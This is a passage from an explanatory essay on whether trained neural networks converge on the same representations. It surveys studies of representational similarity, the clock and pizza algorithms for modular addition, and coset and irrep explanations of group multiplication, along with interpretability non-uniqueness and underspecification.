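Untrained networks can also have similar representations, which is a problem for any argument that similarity shows networks have reached a common optimum. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that randomly initialised language models are more alike than trained ones, and attributes much of the remaining similarity after training to their common architecture. Calibrating against shuffled inputs doesn't remove this effect, because two untrained networks that roughly preserve their inputs will agree on matching inputs but not on shuffled ones, so their similarity will still count as real.

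But the comparison doesn't rule out that training makes networks converge. Untrained networks can be similar because they preserve the structure of the same inputs. Training may replace this trivial similarity with a smaller similarity in what the networks have learned, and a single score can't distinguish the two. Comparing vision and language models is more informative because they receive different kinds of input. Their similarity can't come from copying the same pixels or words, although pictures and captions still describe the same human world.

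Architecture may still affect how similar networks' representations are after training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. By CKA, the three models' representations were more similar to each other than to the encoder's, but neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups. This is weak evidence about the effect of either architecture or training objective, because the comparison included only four models and both factors changed together.

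Similarity also varies with training data and objectives. Bangachev and colleagues used regression to predict the similarity of 435 pairs of representations from the properties of the models. Pairs were more alike when both models had more training data, were more recent, or worked with text. They also cite a 2024 study by Ciernik and colleagues, which found that models with similar training objectives are more alike. But capable models tend to be newer and to have more training data, so comparing existing models can't establish which property causes the similarity.

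Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained predictors of the same design to forecast what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each predictor received images through a different vision encoder with fixed weights. They then compared each predictor with a reference predictor that used the small DINOv2 encoder.

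After one epoch, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders, so the encoders' similarity had not simply carried over to them. Between epochs 1 and 10, predictors with transformer-based encoders often became more alike again. The predictor with a ResNet encoder remained different from the others in all five environments. The similarities did not increase steadily up to epoch 50.

The recovery suggests that learning to predict the same world can make representations more alike. However, each predictor forecast the features of its own encoder, so the networks did not have exactly the same objective. The ResNet predictor also planned poorly, with a 26% success rate on the pushing task compared with 90% for the reference. Its representation may differ because of its encoder's architecture, its targets or its greater distance from a good solution.

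### Separating a common optimum from common inputs

Shi and colleagues list five conditions that can affect whether training produces similar representations: the data, the amount of data, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure. Existing comparisons usually change several of these at once, so a decisive experiment would vary the tasks and the inputs independently.

We could distinguish between the two explanations by simulating a world whose states and probabilities are known, so that we can calculate the lowest attainable loss. Some networks would receive camera images of each scene and others sonar readings, with both sensors providing the same information about the scene's state. Some would have to report one set of facts about the scene and others an unrelated set. All would have the same architecture and training procedure. The two explanations make different predictions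 about this experiment.

| | Same tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensor | Similar on either explanation | Similar only if common inputs are the cause |
| Different sensors | Similar only if a common optimum is the cause | Not similar on either explanation |

Any similarity in the last case would have to come from the architecture, the training procedure or the states of the world that both groups observe. Untrained networks would provide a baseline for the architecture's effect, and repeating the experiment with a second architecture would test that effect further.

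None of the studies above fills in the whole table. Ziyin and colleagues' experiment with scrambled digits covers one case on a small scale, and the perfect alignment they found favours a common optimum combined with the bias of training. But the scrambling was linear, so a single layer could undo it, which is much easier than translating sonar into pictures.

The experiment should also track how similarity changes with the excess loss ε. If a common optimum causes the similarity, networks with the same tasks but different sensors should become steadily more alike as ε approaches zero. If similarity stops rising while ε is still falling, as it did in the Pythia models, approaching the optimum can't be the main reason for the remaining similarity.

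## Can equally accurate networks reach the same answers by different methods?

Similarity scores don't show how networks use their representations. For small mathematical tasks, researchers can often work out a network's computation from its weights and activations. They can also test two networks on every possible input to check whether both compute the same function.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again at 12. With a modulus of p, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible questions. They trained small transformers on 80% of the questions and kept the networks that answered the remaining 20% without error.

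Each number starts as an arbitrary symbol with its own trainable vector, so the network has to discover that 4 comes after 3. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a trained transformer had arranged the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). The network then adds the angles of a and b using the identities

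cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The logit of each possible answer c is cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

With one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.994, so a little noise could cause an error. Networks therefore add the scores from several circles. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which would give the correct answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

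### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call this method the clock. They found that other networks use a method they call the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the line.

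On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To compute 10 + 3, the clock method adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two positions, which is at 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the midpoint's angle also gives 30°.

The clock method has to multiply coordinates of a and b, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Its logits are approximately

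|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the network less certain when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. Using several circles can compensate, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% accurate with three. A clock network needed only three circles to answer every question correctly.

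To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, a setting that ranges from fixed, uniform attention at 0 to ordinary attention at 1. Networks usually learned the pizza method at low rates and the clock method at high rates, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock method. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

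These two methods don't cover every solution. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later work.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clocks and pizzas have different representations. They grouped hidden units by frequency and examined each group's activations before the ReLU. In Zhong and colleagues' example networks, both types formed nearly the same disc, the shape expected from the pizza method. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks.

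In networks that joined the vectors for a and b end to end instead of adding them, the hidden layer formed a torus rather than a disc, with the four coordinates (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). Adding the coordinates of a to those of b turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see both shapes as versions of one universal structure. But this map can't be undone, because the disc doesn't distinguish all the pairs of inputs. The representations are therefore different if two representations count as the same only when an invertible linear map connects them.

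### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that allows every combination to be undone. Rearranging cards is another. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one. Researchers have trained networks to predict that single rearrangement from the two, but disagree about how the networks do it.

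*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that the networks multiply matrices. We can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined rearrangement. The basic ways of doing this are called irreducible representations, or irreps, a mathematical term that doesn't refer to a network's activations. For modular addition, the irreps are essentially rotations, one for each frequency, so the clock is a special case of this method.

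According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. In their main network, the scores from two irreps explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the hidden activity corresponding to one of these products raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

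They found this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but the irreducible representations the networks used varied with the random seed. They call this weak universality because the networks' solutions belong to the same family but aren't identical.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication except with the simplest irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They propose that hidden units instead sort rearrangements into cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

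One pair of units can test whether a combination belongs to this coset. The first rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to some middle place, and the second moves a card from some middle place to place 5. The combination moves the card from 1 to 5 only if the two middle places are the same. The five middle places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement, and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so the two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. One ReLU turns on for positive sums and the other for negative sums, so both stay off only when the combination is in the coset. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, the network can identify the whole rearrangement.

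Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of the units in 228 networks were at least partly organised by cosets. They also replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one unit compute what otherwise takes two. The loss fell, as their explanation predicts, though the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this. They prove that certain kinds of coset produce logits that correlate with the traces, so much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations.

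Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconcile the two. They found that the matrices of an irrep permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights. For five cards, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and rearranging the cards rearranges the vectors. The irreps are therefore present, but the network doesn't have to multiply general matrices.

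Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times as fast as trying every input. Their explanation may be incomplete for the other 55%. They couldn't obtain useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studied the role of irreps theoretically for arbitrary finite groups.

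### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of cosets to modular addition. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a coset and only 10 is in both.

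A prime modulus such as 67 doesn't allow this exact method, but a wave can approximate it. With a modulus of 66, a unit with frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6. With a modulus of 67, it responds most to 0, slightly less to 6 and 61, and less still to 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Different frequencies give different approximate cosets, and the correct answer is the number that fits them all best.

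They prove that the number of random frequencies this requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 59,000, their bound requires only 11.

They tested the description on clocks, pizzas and simpler networks with up to four layers. In most training conditions, replacing the hidden units with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy, although later transformer layers needed more complicated waves. This is good evidence that the networks share a scheme, but that scheme leaves many details unspecified. Whether accurate networks use the same method for modular addition therefore depends on how detailed the description of the method is.

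| What we compare | Do accurate networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all questions | Yes |
| General scheme | Largely, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Shape of the first hidden layer, for one frequency | Usually a disc or a torus, depending on the architecture |
| Frequencies | No, they vary between training runs |

The frequencies can vary because the task is symmetric. If we multiply every number by 17, a correct sum modulo 59 stays correct, because 17a + 17b = 17(a + b). Relabelling the numbers this way turns a network with frequency 1 into one with frequency 17 and leaves its loss over all questions unchanged, so neither frequency has an advantage under the objective.

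This freedom greatly affects similarity scores. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of questions, so if two networks share no frequencies, linear regression and linear CKA both give a score of zero for their first hidden layers before the ReLU, even if the networks use the same algorithm. There are 29 distinct frequencies for p = 59, so two networks with three random frequencies each would share none 71% of the time.

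A more abstract description of how networks work makes agreement easier to find but less informative. The most abstract description, that all accurate networks "add correctly", gives no information about their representations. McCracken and colleagues' scheme is more informative because it excludes some accurate networks, such as one that memorises every answer. But even if every network follows this scheme, their representations could still differ by more than a rotation or a linear map.

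### How many explanations fit one network?

Disagreements like the one over permutations can also arise because the tests for an explanation are too lenient. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a single network, which had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or.

Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret each of its units as a logic gate. Using it, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

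The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. For example, exclusive-or can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether some units store "A or B", researchers copy the units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and groups of units. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

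As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this experiment had only one. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that more tasks leave fewer solutions.

The network's weights and activations were fixed throughout, so these counts don't show that the optimal representation varies. But they weaken the evidence from studies that assign algorithms to networks. If two algorithms both fit one network, finding different algorithms in two networks doesn't prove that the networks work differently.

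Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. If uniqueness matters, they suggest, researchers could require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, including those outside the circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since that would rule out a completely different explanation just for having one more unit. In the work on permutations, the absolute-value experiment and the accuracy proofs both distinguished between explanations that had seemed equally good, so stricter tests can help.

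It isn't clear how far the problem extends to large models, where nobody can list every circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale needs to show why.

### The same picture from different parts

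*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so we can also display the activity of each hidden unit as a picture. Some networks came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others were trained with SGD to copy the finished picture. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks built the picture from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation.

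A network that draws a symmetrical face could calculate the distance from the centre line once and use it to place both eyes, or it could place each eye separately. The finished faces would be identical, but changing one weight could move both eyes together in the first network and only one eye in the second. The second network's representation of symmetry is fractured, and it would also be entangled if the same change distorted the mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as two representations that match in what we observe but respond differently to interventions.

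Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect even as their performance improves, but the picture experiment is weak evidence for this. Each network trained by gradient descent had only one picture to copy, whereas the evolved networks had produced a series of others on the way to the final one. The difference could therefore come from the narrow goal rather than from gradient descent itself. Vafidis and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks on many related tasks, and those networks did learn an orderly code for the hidden variables. Large models also learn many tasks, though we can't assume that those tasks favor orderly parts everywhere.

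### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

In all these examples, the networks give the same answers on every input the researchers care about. Most real tasks have far too many possible inputs to check, so two models can have equal test scores without computing the same function. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use.

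They illustrate the problem with a simple, standard model of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, cases initially grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can't distinguish β = 0.5 and D = 5 from β = 0.35 and D = 20, because both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Yet the share of people infected at the peak is about 23% for the first pair of values and 58% for the second.

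D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical systems. Image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. The team found similar differences in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Kapoor and colleagues later tested image classifiers on altered photographs, and their results suggest that the differences arise mainly in the layers nearer the output.

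Different methods can have the same loss because the loss is an average over the data and doesn't depend on what a function does with inputs that never occur there. For example, if two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data and the target is x₁, then the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all have zero loss. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they output 1, −1 and 0. Neither more data of the same kind nor training closer to the optimum would distinguish these functions.

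Underspecification therefore challenges the first step in the argument from optimality, the claim that only one function is optimal. Networks trained on modular addition challenge the second step, because they compute the same answers from different representations. A penalty on large weights can break some of these ties, but a unique optimum can still be the wrong function outside the training data. In the example with two equal inputs, penalising the squared weights of a linear model would select (x₁ + x₂)/2, even though the intended answer was x₁.

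Large models learn from much more varied data, which should rule out many alternatives. But new data can distinguish two functions only if it includes inputs on which the functions disagree. A few examples where x₁ and x₂ differ would do more to identify the intended function than a million where they are equal.
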